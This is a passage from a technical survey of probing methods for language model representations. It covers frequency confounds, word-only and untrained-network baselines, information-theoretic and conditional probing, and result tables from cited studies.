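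Frequency alone can therefore raise a probe's score. In the earlier 100-token example, "the" occurs 40 times, and "dog", "see" and "walk" occur 20 times each. A probe given only these frequencies could label the most common word a determiner and the others nouns. It would get 72 tokens right, compared with 40 for always guessing "determiner".

Martinez Alonso and Plank (2016), in *When is multitask learning effective?*, used linear regression to predict a word's log frequency from its own label and the labels of the words on either side. Part-of-speech tags explained 68% of the variation in log frequency, dependency labels 64%, and named-entity labels 26%. Frequency is therefore probably a bigger problem for probes of parts of speech and dependency labels than for probes of names. A word's own label would explain less than these percentages, because they include the contribution of the neighbouring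 labels.

Rare words can have different tags from common words even when they share an ending. Baayen and Sproat, in *Estimating Lexical Priors for Low-Frequency Syncretic Forms*, looked at Dutch words ending in "-en", which can be verbs or plural nouns. Verbs made up 58% of all tokens with this ending, but only 31% of the words that occurred exactly once. Common "-en" words include auxiliary verbs such as *hebben* ("have") and *kunnen* ("can"). Most rare ones are nouns, because Dutch forms new nouns more freely than new verbs.

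Baayen and Sproat then held out one tenth of the tokens at a time and looked at the words that did not occur in the rest. In the first of ten runs, these unseen tokens included 124 verbs and 325 nouns. The proportions among all tokens predicted 260 verbs, while those among words seen once predicted 139. A majority-tag baseline would be right 28% of the time if it tagged every unseen "-en" word as a verb, and 72% of the time if it tagged them all as nouns. The best fallback tag for unseen words is therefore the most common tag among words seen once.

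The difference is sometimes smaller. English "-ed" forms can be past participles or simple past tenses. In the Brown Corpus, participles made up about 60% of all such tokens and about 63% of the forms that occurred only once.

### Probes get more examples of common words

Suppose "walk" is a noun 60% of the time in the language as a whole. If it occurs once in the training sentences, that example has a 40% chance of being a verb, in which case a majority-tag baseline will store the wrong tag. The chance of storing the wrong tag falls to 25% with 11 examples and about 2% with 101.

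The number of examples of a word affects how a probe is trained, even if the word is unambiguous. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the total error over all tokens, so 200 examples of "dog" influence the weights much more than one example of "hedgehog". A probe too small to store every word's label will mostly store the labels of common words.

Accuracy rises with training frequency in Yasunaga and colleagues' results, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found a strong correlation between frequency and probe accuracy. Probes may do worse on rare words because they have had too few examples of them. The language model may also have worse vectors for these words, since words that are rare in a treebank are usually rare in the model's training text too. *Probing for Semantic Classes* (2019) offers this second explanation for its probes' lower accuracy on rare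 word meanings. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the probe the same number of training examples for every word.

### Language models encode frequency

A probe can use word frequency only if the representations encode it, and static word vectors do, at least partly. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) plotted several sets of vectors along the two directions in which they vary most, and common words visibly separated from rare ones. Gong and colleagues found that over 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, though 80% would be rare by chance because rare words made up that share of the vocabulary. They suggest that the two groups separate because training updates the vectors of common words more often and so moves them further from their starting points.

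Linear methods can also recover something close to frequency from the embedding layers of larger models. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, used each subword's input vector to predict the logarithm of the average probability that the model assigns to that subword. This explained 81% of the variation in Pythia 2.8B and 66% in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. It explained 89% in GPT-2, but that model uses the same vectors for input and output, and the output vectors directly help determine the probabilities. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes to predict subword frequency at successive stages of Pythia's training.

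Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared distances between the input vectors of words in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B with differences in the words' frequency rank. The match with frequency improved gradually throughout training, whereas in Pythia the match with parts of speech peaked after about 15% of training. They caution that they cannot separate the effects of frequency from those of being a function word, such as "the" or "of", and the same problem affects probes.

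The evidence for contextual layers comes mainly from BERT and its relatives. A few dimensions of BERT's and RoBERTa's vectors have unusually large values. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the size of these values correlated with how common the token was in the model's training text. In BERT, the correlation for one dimension was strong in the early layers and faded towards the end, while for another it peaked in the middle layers. A difference in probe accuracy between two layers could therefore partly reflect how easily the probe can read frequency from each. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) also found that contextual vectors of words with similar frequencies cluster together in English, Spanish and Arabic.

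In the last layer of newer models, the frequency information may concern the next word, not the one the model has just read. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In five of them, a few dimensions with extreme values consistently helped the model predict common words next. Setting 36 of Pythia-12B's 5,120 dimensions to zero cut its accuracy at predicting the next word from 43.0% to 34.3%. These results are weaker evidence of a problem for part-of-speech probes, because those probes label the word just read.

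### Averaging over word types

Type-weighted accuracy prevents a few common words from dominating the score. But many types occur only once in a test set, so the probe's accuracy on each of them is either 0% or 100%. One annotation error on such a rare word counts as much as hundreds of errors on "the".

Scoring by type also gives less weight to ambiguous words. If 14% of types are ambiguous, 86% of the score comes from words with only one tag, for which memorising the tag is enough. A high type-weighted score is therefore poor evidence that a representation encodes a word's category in context. It is better evidence that the model has learned which words in its vocabulary are nouns.

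### Reporting accuracy by frequency band

Another option is to sort test words into bands by their frequency in the probe's training data and report the accuracy of the probe and the baseline in each band. Researchers have done this for taggers, parsers and some probes. *An Investigation of the Interactions Between Pre-Trained Word Embeddings* adds one to every word's count, so that unseen words also get a band, then takes the logarithm of each word's relative frequency and rounds it down to a whole number.

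The main drawback of scoring each frequency band separately is that scores for small bands are less precise. Yasunaga and colleagues report 92.25% accuracy on unseen words. Assuming independent errors, the margin of error is about 0.9 points, compared with less than 0.1 points for words with over 100 training examples. Their French test set contains only 356 unseen tokens, so the margin at the same accuracy would be nearly three points. The bands also contain different mixtures of tags, so each needs its own baseline.

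*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests models' grammar without a probe. It uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, with common, rare or very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives, and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. In seven models, accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. Accuracy fell little on agreement, as in "this book" against "these book". It fell most where the answer depended on knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. Function words stayed the same throughout, so the test provides little evidence about them. Still, the small losses suggest that a probe's poor results on rare words may partly be due to how the probe was trained.

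### Matching words on frequency

Researchers can also choose nouns and verbs in pairs with nearly the same frequency, so that frequency no longer predicts the tag. In the 100-token example, "dog" and "see" both occur 20 times, and a probe given only their frequencies would score 50%. Matching does not prevent memorisation, because a probe could still learn a label for each word.

*Quantifying Cognitive Factors in Lexical Decline* (2021) used a similar procedure to study why words fall out of use. It paired each declining word with a stable one that had the same part of speech and a similar frequency and length. To study parts of speech, researchers would instead pair words with different tags but similar frequency and length. No published probing study appears to have done this with nouns and verbs.

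Matching words by frequency requires discarding a lot of data. No noun is as common as "the", so the most common determiners would have to be left out. Even within one part of speech, good matches can be scarce. *Group-matching algorithms for subjects and items* (2021) gives the example of English verbs, of which only 134 of 3,727 are irregular, and these are on average more common than the regular ones. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Greek inflection, uses mostly rare words to limit recall, but still includes eight common verbs among its 300 because the most irregular verbs are often very common.

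The relevant frequency is how often a word appears in the language model's training text, which is often not public. Macocco and colleagues therefore estimated frequencies from Wikipedia articles. Training a model on text with controlled frequencies is more reliable but takes more compute. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) did this for the singular and plural forms of 60 verbs. The model made more errors on a form when the verb's other form was more common, even if the first form's count stayed the same. Matching words only on their own frequency may therefore not fully remove the effect of frequency.

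### A frequency-only baseline

The simplest check is to train the same kind of probe on only the word's log frequency. A linear probe would divide the frequency scale into intervals and assign one tag to each, perhaps "noun" to the rarest words and "determiner" to the most common. Its accuracy would show how well a probe could do on a representation that encoded only frequency. No published probing study appears to report this baseline for parts of speech. Martinez Alonso and Plank's regression is similar, but it predicts frequency from tags.

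The baseline takes little compute, but subtracting its score from the probe's would not isolate grammatical information. Frequency and category are correlated, so a probe may label a noun correctly because the vector encodes the word's rarity, its category, or both. Removing frequency information from the vectors may also remove information about category.

For words in the probe's training data, a word-only baseline already accounts for frequency, because the word determines its frequency. A frequency-only baseline would be more useful for words absent from that data. The probe has no memorised label for these words, but the language model may still encode that they are rare, which makes "noun" a good guess.

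## Baselines that see the word but not the sentence

A probe can beat the majority-tag baseline just by guessing better on unseen words. Researchers therefore also use word-only baselines, which are probes trained in the usual way on an input that identifies the word but contains no information about the sentence. Several such inputs exist, and they differ in how much information they contain besides the word's identity.

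### One-hot codes, fastText vectors and the embedding layer

A linear probe on one-hot codes is another form of the majority-tag baseline. A one-hot code is a list with one position for each word type, with a one at the word's own position and zeros everywhere else. If the vocabulary is "the", "dog", "see" and "walk", the code for "dog" is (0, 1, 0, 0). When the probe multiplies this list by its weights, only the weights for that word contribute, so each word type has its own score for every tag. Training moves the probe's probabilities for a word towards how often each tag occurs in the word's training examples, and the probe then predicts the most frequent tag.

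All one-hot codes are equally far apart. "Dog" is no closer to "cat" than to "the", so nothing the probe learns about "cat" helps it with "dog". The probe tags familiar words correctly only by memorising their labels, and it can only guess on unseen words. Its score therefore estimates how well a probe can do by memorising labels alone.

FastText learns one fixed vector per word from plain text. It builds each vector from the word's character sequences and trains it to help predict neighbouring words. Because the vectors reflect spelling and usual contexts, they encode a word's category as well as its identity, and a probe can often correctly tag a word that was not in its training data, such as "hedgehogs". But since "walk" has the same vector in every sentence, the probe cannot distinguish the noun from the verb.

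The third input is the embedding layer of the model under study. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) clustered embedding-layer vectors, inspected the clusters by hand and compared them with psycholinguistic measures. The clusters reflected a range of information about meaning, so this layer carries much more than a word's identity. Bondielli and colleagues' probes reached 88% accuracy at the embedding layer, which could come from memorised labels, word-level category or both.

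Comparing a later layer with the embedding layer keeps everything within one model, whereas fastText vectors come from separate training. But the embedding layer only has vectors for subwords. If the model splits "hedgehogs" into pieces, the baseline may have to use an average of their vectors, and a later layer could do better just by combining the pieces. Running the whole model on the word by itself avoids this problem by letting the model combine the subwords, although a single word is unusual input for a language model. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) used this baseline to check its probes of word meaning, and accuracy was lower without the sentence on all four of its tasks.

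A contextual representation that beats one-hot codes may encode only word-level category. It also has to beat fastText vectors or the embedding layer to support a claim about in-context category.

### Measuring the gain in bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) compared one-hot codes and fastText vectors with multilingual BERT. They used treebanks in eleven languages to measure how much uncertainty about the label remained with each input. In the notation introduced earlier, H(T) is the entropy of the labels, and H(T|R) is the entropy that remains once the representation R is known.

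Nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly, because the true probabilities are unknown. A probe provides an estimate through its cross-entropy. If *q*(*t*ᵢ|*r*ᵢ) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label of test token *i*, then for *N* tokens:

cross-entropy = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *q*(*t*ᵢ|*r*ᵢ)

A probe's cross-entropy on a token is one bit if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and 0.15 bits if it gives it 0.9. On average, the cross-entropy is at least as high as the true conditional entropy H(T|R), and the excess depends on how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, however complex. For each estimate, they trained 50 multi-layer probes with randomly chosen sizes and settings, kept the one that did best on a validation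 set, and reported its cross-entropy on the test set.

They define the gain as the uncertainty that the representation removes beyond what the word-only input removes:

gain = H(T|word-only input) − H(T|representation)

### Results in eleven languages

The first table gives the part-of-speech results in bits. Rounding makes some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the columns.

| Language | Training tokens | H(T) | Left with one-hot | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | BERT's gain over fastText |
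|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
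| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

In English, one-hot codes remove 82% of the uncertainty about a word's part of speech. FastText vectors remove another 7%, and BERT a further 4%. The corresponding accuracies are 85%, 90% and 95%, so BERT still makes half as many errors as fastText.

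BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that most of the information needed for part-of-speech tagging is in the word itself, and that the task is a poor way to study the syntax in contextual representations.

In Finnish, BERT's gain depends heavily on the baseline. It is 0.54 bits over one-hot codes, more than in English, but fastText does slightly better than BERT without any information about the sentence. The gain over one-hot codes therefore doesn't show that BERT's Finnish vectors carry much information about the sentence. Finnish test words often appear in forms that were absent from the probe's training data. FastText vectors reflect the endings of these forms, and the probe's accuracy rises from 82% with one-hot codes to 96% with fastText.

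For dependency labels, each probe received the vectors of both the word and the word it depends on, so a probe given word-only vectors amounts to the word-pair baseline described earlier.

| Language | H(T) | Left with one-hot | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | BERT's gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 4.03 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 4.24 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
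| English | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 4.42 | 1.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 4.17 | 1.50 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 4.01 | 2.26 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 3.78 | 2.44 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 3.64 | 1.85 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 3.95 | 2.01 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 3.83 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

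BERT beat fastText in every language here, as expected for labels that depend more on the sentence, but Pimentel and colleagues describe the advantage as modest, at most 12% in English and under 5% in five other languages. These percentages are shares of the total entropy H(T), and knowing the word alone removes most of that entropy. BERT removes 55% of the entropy that remains after fastText for English dependency labels and 41% for English parts of speech, but only 4% for Turkish dependency labels.

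The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the fastText vectors came from a separate model for each language, while a single BERT model covered all eleven. Vectors specialised for Finnish or Turkish might beat BERT on that language even if BERT makes good use of the sentence.

### Why some gains are negative

In theory the gain cannot be negative. A contextual vector is almost certainly unique to one word in one sentence, so it identifies the word. Someone with unlimited resources could recover the word from BERT's vector and then look up that word's fastText vector. BERT's vector must therefore carry at least as much information about the tag as the fastText vector does.

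The measured gain can be negative because it is the difference between two estimates, both of which tend to be too high:

measured gain = true gain + excess of the word-only probe − excess of the BERT probe

The Turkish gain for parts of speech is −0.13 bits. Since the true gain is at least zero, the BERT probe's excess must be at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning to recover the word from its contextual vector with limited training data. But the amount of data doesn't fully explain them, since Finnish has a negative gain with over 160,000 training tokens and Marathi has a positive one with about 3,000, although Marathi's figures are very imprecise because it has only 412 test tokens.

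The estimates for one-hot codes are also too high. No fixed word vector can carry more information about the tag than the word's identity does, yet in English fastText leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag and one-hot codes leave 0.64. Calculating H(T|W) from the treebank counts gives 0.26 bits, but such figures are too low, as noted earlier. The true English value is probably between 0.26 and 0.39. The gap between the count-based and one-hot estimates is much wider in Finnish, where they are 0.06 and 0.80 bits.

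### Can a representation hold more than the sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues also used this theory to question the purpose of probing. Their argument concerns mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a tag T and a sentence S it is I(T;S) = H(T) − H(T|S). According to the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, no calculation performed on S can increase its mutual information with T. The argument then has three steps:

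1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they carry no more information about the tags than the sentence does.
2. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. The sentence therefore carries no more information than the vectors do.
3. The sentence and its vectors must carry exactly the same amount of information about the tags.

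This argument applies to BERT and to any other model that gives different sentences different vectors, however badly it was trained. A perfect probe would measure how much information the sentence adds about a tag beyond what the word itself provides. That amount is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every such model.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the probe can do unlimited computation. Hewitt and colleagues gave the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version but is far less useful to someone without the key. Similarly, a system that gave every sentence its own serial number would preserve all the information about the tags while making none of them easier to predict. They concluded that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*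 proposes instead to define a system's knowledge as exactly what the system makes easier to predict.

Pimentel and colleagues had acknowledged this alternative and called for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. Their own results illustrate the need for one. They tested probes on one-hot codes, whose vectors they adjusted during training, and on fixed random vectors. Both identify the word equally well, but for Czech parts of speech, the probe left 0.35 bits of uncertainty with one-hot codes and 0.57 with random vectors.

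Pimentel and Cotterell later revised the theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They pointed out that the earlier analysis describes only the case of unlimited data, in which there would be no reason to use a pretrained model. Their new measure depends on how much information a learner can extract after a given number of training examples. By this measure, processing a sentence can add information, and an input can mislead the learner. With very little training data, BERT's vectors provided less information than a simple table of tag probabilities, because the probe overfitted. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, provided more information than the other contextual models.

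Statements about how much information a layer contains therefore mean little without specifying the type of probe and the amount of training data.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting one probe's score from another's can also hide information that a representation contains. In the earlier text of 100 tokens, "walk" is a noun 12 times and a verb 8 times. Suppose a representation marks the eight verb uses and is identical for all other tokens. It contains exactly the information that the majority-tag baseline lacks, but a probe that uses it alone does badly. The probe gets the eight verbs right and has to give the other 92 tokens the same tag. The best choice is "determiner", which is correct 40 times, so the probe's accuracy is 48%.

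| Input to the probe | Correct tags out of 100 | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 92 | 0.19 bits |
| The representation alone | 48 | 1.41 bits |
| Both together | 100 | 0 bits |

Adding the representation to the word's identity raises accuracy by 8 points, the most possible here. A researcher who saw only the standard comparison might conclude that the representation contains nothing of interest, because on its own it scores 44 points below the baseline.

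Hewitt and colleagues turned this idea into a method, conditional probing. It requires two probes. The first receives the word-only input B followed by the representation R. The second receives B followed by a list of zeros as long as R, so that both probes have inputs of the same size. If Perf is the probe's performance on test data, the conditional gain is:

conditional gain = Perf(B, R) − Perf(B, 0)

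Both probes have the word-only input, so R's score doesn't depend on whether R repeats information that B already contains. Pimentel and colleagues also define their gain as a conditional quantity, but in practice they train one probe on the representation alone and another on the word-only input. A representation that has lost some information about the word can therefore get a low or negative score, even if it contains a good deal about the sentence.

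### Usable information

The theory behind conditional probing comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) by Xu and colleagues. It measures how much a limited set of probes can extract from an input. Call the set V. It might contain all linear probes, for example. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe *f* in the set can achieve:

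H_V(T|R) = min over *f* in V of the average of −log₂ *f*(T|R)

The usable information that R adds to the word-only input B is then:

I_V(R → T|B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B, R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary conditional mutual information, and the data-processing argument applies. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information, just as decrypting a document makes its topic easier to identify. Hewitt and colleagues prove that the quantity is never negative, since a probe can always ignore R by setting the weights on R to zero. Estimates from limited data can still fall below zero.

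*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) applied the idea to large language models, tracking at each layer how easy it is to predict the correct answer to a prompt from the model's internal states.

The choice of V can determine the result. Suppose the text also contains "play", which is usually a verb, and that the representation marks every token whose tag is unusual for that word. The mark then means "verb" for "walk" and "noun" for "play". A linear probe adds the same amounts to the tag scores for the mark whatever the word, so it cannot use the mark to raise "verb" above "noun" for one word and do the reverse for the other. A multi-layer probe can, because it is able to learn combinations of word and mark.

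*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example from a small transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where discs change colour when the opponent surrounds them. A baseline that used which player had placed the disc on each square, ignoring later colour changes, predicted whether the square was black, white or empty with 76.8% accuracy. Adding the model's representation barely changed this (76.7%). But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, adding the representation raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%. Both sets of labels describe the same board, but a linear probe can read the second set from the representation and apparently not the first, because converting between them means swapping the colours on every turn.

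### Parts of speech in deeper layers

Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on ELMo and RoBERTa-base, both now mainly of historical interest. They used linear probes and took each model's embedding layer as the word-only input.

Earlier studies found more syntactic information in the first of ELMo's two contextual layers than in the second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that this might be because the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. Conditional probing can test this explanation because both probes receive the embedding layer. The table shows each layer's gain in bits, first from separate probes and then from conditional probing.

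| Label | Layer 1, separate | Layer 2, separate | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, Penn tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment of the sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The difference between the layers falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for the 17 tags and to 0.01 bits for the Penn tags. Hewitt and Liang's explanation therefore accounts for at least half of the difference in parts of speech. It accounts for less of the difference in dependency labels, which shrinks from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, and for none of the difference in named entities.

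With separate probes, part-of-speech information appears to decline in RoBERTa's later layers. Conditional probing shows that the information the model adds to the embedding layer remains available much deeper into the network. The decline comes from information already in the embedding layer, such as a word's usual category, which becomes harder for a linear probe to read. This loss lowers the later layers' results with separate probes but not with conditional probing, where the probe can still get that information from the embedding layer. The differences are small, since all the part-of-speech gains lie within a range of about 0.05 bits. For dependency labels, conditioning made the layers more alike, and for names and sentiment it left the trend unchanged.

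When a probe's accuracy fell from one layer of RoBERTa to the next, the model still retained the part-of-speech information that depended on context. So a fall in accuracy alone may not mean that a model has discarded parts of speech. This matters for claims about where a model handles grammar.

A conditional gain can still reflect more than a word's category in context. The probes in this experiment were linear, and the baseline for a word of several subwords was the average of their vectors. If a later layer combines the subwords of a rare word, or makes its usual category easier for a linear probe to extract, the gain increases even without any information from the rest of the sentence. Repeating the experiment with multi-layer probes, or with the word run through the model by itself as the baseline, would help separate these effects.

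### Newer models and the room above the baseline

Recent studies have adapted conditional probing to other shortcuts. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, studied an AI agent that ran on Qwen3-32B and answered customers' requests by calling external functions. One call may need the output of another, as when the agent looks up a customer and then uses the customer's number to find an order. Their probe predicted which pairs of calls were linked this way. The obvious shortcut is the order of the calls, so the baseline was five numbers describing their positions.

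Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random linked pair above a random unlinked one. The positions alone scored 0.792, and adding the model's representations raised this to 0.869. A stronger baseline also included the names of the functions, the nearest equivalent of word identity in this task. It scored 0.823, and the representations added 0.041. Adding representations from a copy of the network with random weights to the position baseline lowered its score to 0.738. Since usable information cannot be negative, the drop probably reflects overfitting, as the probe had 10,240 extra inputs and only 1,129 pairs of calls to learn from.

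The size of a conditional gain also depends on how much the baseline leaves unexplained. In the 100-token example, a perfect representation gains 8 points. With separate tags for infinitives and present-tense verbs, the baseline falls to 83%, and the same representation would gain 17 points. Likewise, BERT's gain for Czech parts of speech could not have exceeded 0.11 bits, because only that much uncertainty about the tags remained after fastText.

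Garg proposes dividing the gain by the available headroom. The floor is the score of the baseline, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input:

share of headroom = (score of baseline and representation together − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The probe predicted how precise the combined evidence was and was scored by the share of variation it explained. When the test data became noisier, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the data contained less information to find. The headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33, while the share recovered stayed at 0.95. Without the headroom figures, the drop could be mistaken for a worse representation. In a part-of-speech experiment, a gap between two languages or kinds of text could also come from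 a difference in headroom.

The ceiling on accuracy is unknown for most grammatical labels, and it can be far below 100%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, studied a label whose ceiling is clearly that low. They used audiobook recordings in which a program had graded the emphasis on each word as none, some or strong, based on pitch, loudness and duration. A majority-label baseline was right on 62.0% of words. A linear probe on the embedding layer of Qwen3.8 27B was right on 62.9%, and one on the best contextual layer was right on 66.7%.

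Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also trained a more powerful classifier that reads the whole sentence as a sequence of vectors. It reached 66.6% with one fixed random vector per word type and 68.0% with vectors from the best frozen language model. With the random vectors, the classifier learned only from word sequences and emphasis labels, yet it matched the linear probe on Qwen and came within 1.4 points of the best result for a frozen model.

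Qwen's best contextual layer is 3.8 points more accurate than its embedding layer, which eliminates only 10% of the embedding layer's errors. But where two people had read the same text aloud, their emphasis matched on only 63.8% of words, so no text-based method could come close to 100%. The maximum accuracy can be higher than this agreement rate. If 80% of readers stress a word, two readers agree 68% of the time, while always predicting stress is right 80% of the time. The best text models in the study, which were trained for this task, reached 68.8%. If that is close to the maximum, the contextual layer achieves about 64% of the possible improvement over the embedding layer. That share will fall if better methods raise the estimate of the maximum.

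## Untrained networks and memorised neighbouring words

Word-only baselines measure how well a probe could do by recognising only the word it has to label. But a contextual representation also carries information about nearby words, and a probe can memorise which tags go with particular word sequences. The probe may then label ambiguous words correctly even if the model has not encoded their category in context.

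For example, the majority-tag baseline can be extended to pairs of words. Let *C*(*u*, *w*, *t*) be the number of times word *w* has tag *t* directly after word *u*. For each pair (*u*, *w*), the extended baseline stores the tag *t* with the highest *C*(*u*, *w*, *t*). In the earlier text of 100 tokens, the original baseline's only errors are the eight uses of "walk" as a verb. If "walk" follows "the" whenever it is a noun and never when it is a verb, the extended baseline gets all 100 tokens right.

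The table of word pairs contains no general rule. It records that "walk" is a noun after "the", but this doesn't help with "this walk" if "this walk" never occurred in the training text. It also needs far more training text than a table of single words, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs. A probe that receives only one token's representation can still work like this table if the representation encodes the identity of both words.

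### An untrained network as a baseline

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found evidence of this kind of memorisation by probing untrained LSTMs. An LSTM, the type of network used in ELMo, reads a sentence one word at a time and combines each word's vector with a running summary of the words already read.

They mainly asked which training task teaches a network the most about syntax. They compared language modelling, translation from English to German, skip-thought (predicting a neighbouring sentence) and autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence). The networks had similar designs and trained on 1 to 63 million sentences from the same sources, except that the translation networks had at most 5 million.

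The baseline was an LSTM with random weights. Its embedding layer gave each word type a random vector, and its upper layers mixed the vectors of neighbouring words in a random but fixed way. The network therefore had no information about categories, but it gave "walk" a different vector after "the" than after "They".

Zhang and Bowman trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on Wall Street Journal text. The probes chose among either 45 part-of-speech tags or 1,327 supertags. In "she was running the office", for example, the supertag of "running" records that the verb takes a noun phrase as its object. They repeated the experiment with 10% and 1% of the probes' training sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the better of two untrained networks and the best language model in each row.

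| Labels | Probe training data | Majority-tag baseline | Untrained LSTM | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |

With all the training data, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points on supertags. It achieved 55% of the language model's gain over the majority-tag baseline on parts of speech and 64% on supertags. A researcher who compared the language model only with that baseline would have attributed the model's whole gain to what it had learned.

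With all the probe data, the untrained network did better than every trained autoencoder on both sets of labels. On supertags, it also slightly outscored a left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences, which reached 84.9%. That model had no access to the words that follow a token, which reveal a lot about the token's supertag.

Untrained networks can also show which differences between layers come from training. In most of the trained networks, the first layer gave better part-of-speech results than the second. The untrained network had the same pattern, with 93.8% for the first layer and 90.3% for the second. Zhang and Bowman concluded that this pattern may come from the design of LSTMs rather than from training.

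### Reducing the probe's training data

When the probes were trained on only 1% of the data, the one on the untrained network fell below the majority-tag baseline for both parts of speech and supertags, while the one on the best language model lost only about 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. Zhang and Bowman suggested that the probe on the untrained network had memorised combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. Such memorisation needs many examples, since a small training set contains few of the combinations in the test text.

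In the smallest experiment, context even lowered accuracy. A probe on the untrained network's embedding layer, where each word has one random vector, scored 79.5% on parts of speech, 5 points more than a probe on the first contextual layer. Mixing in the neighbouring words probably made the word itself harder to recognise, and the probe had too few examples to benefit from the extra information.

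Zhang and Bowman's results show that training makes tags much easier to learn, but part of this advantage comes from information about the category of individual words. With 1% of the data, a probe on the embedding layer of the best language model reached 89.7%, about 10 points above the untrained embedding layer, although neither layer contains information about the sentence. At the first contextual layer, the gap was about 20 points. Roughly half of the trained network's advantage was therefore present before it processed any context.

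In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) compared BERT's embedding layer with its sixth contextual layer on dependency labels, giving each probe the vectors of both linked words. The embedding layer did better with up to 1,024 training examples, and the sixth layer overtook it only with more. This is the opposite of what should happen if the sixth layer encoded the labels more directly, because its advantage would then be greatest when the probe had few examples. On a second task, deciding whether one word depends on another, the embedding layer led with up to 512 examples.

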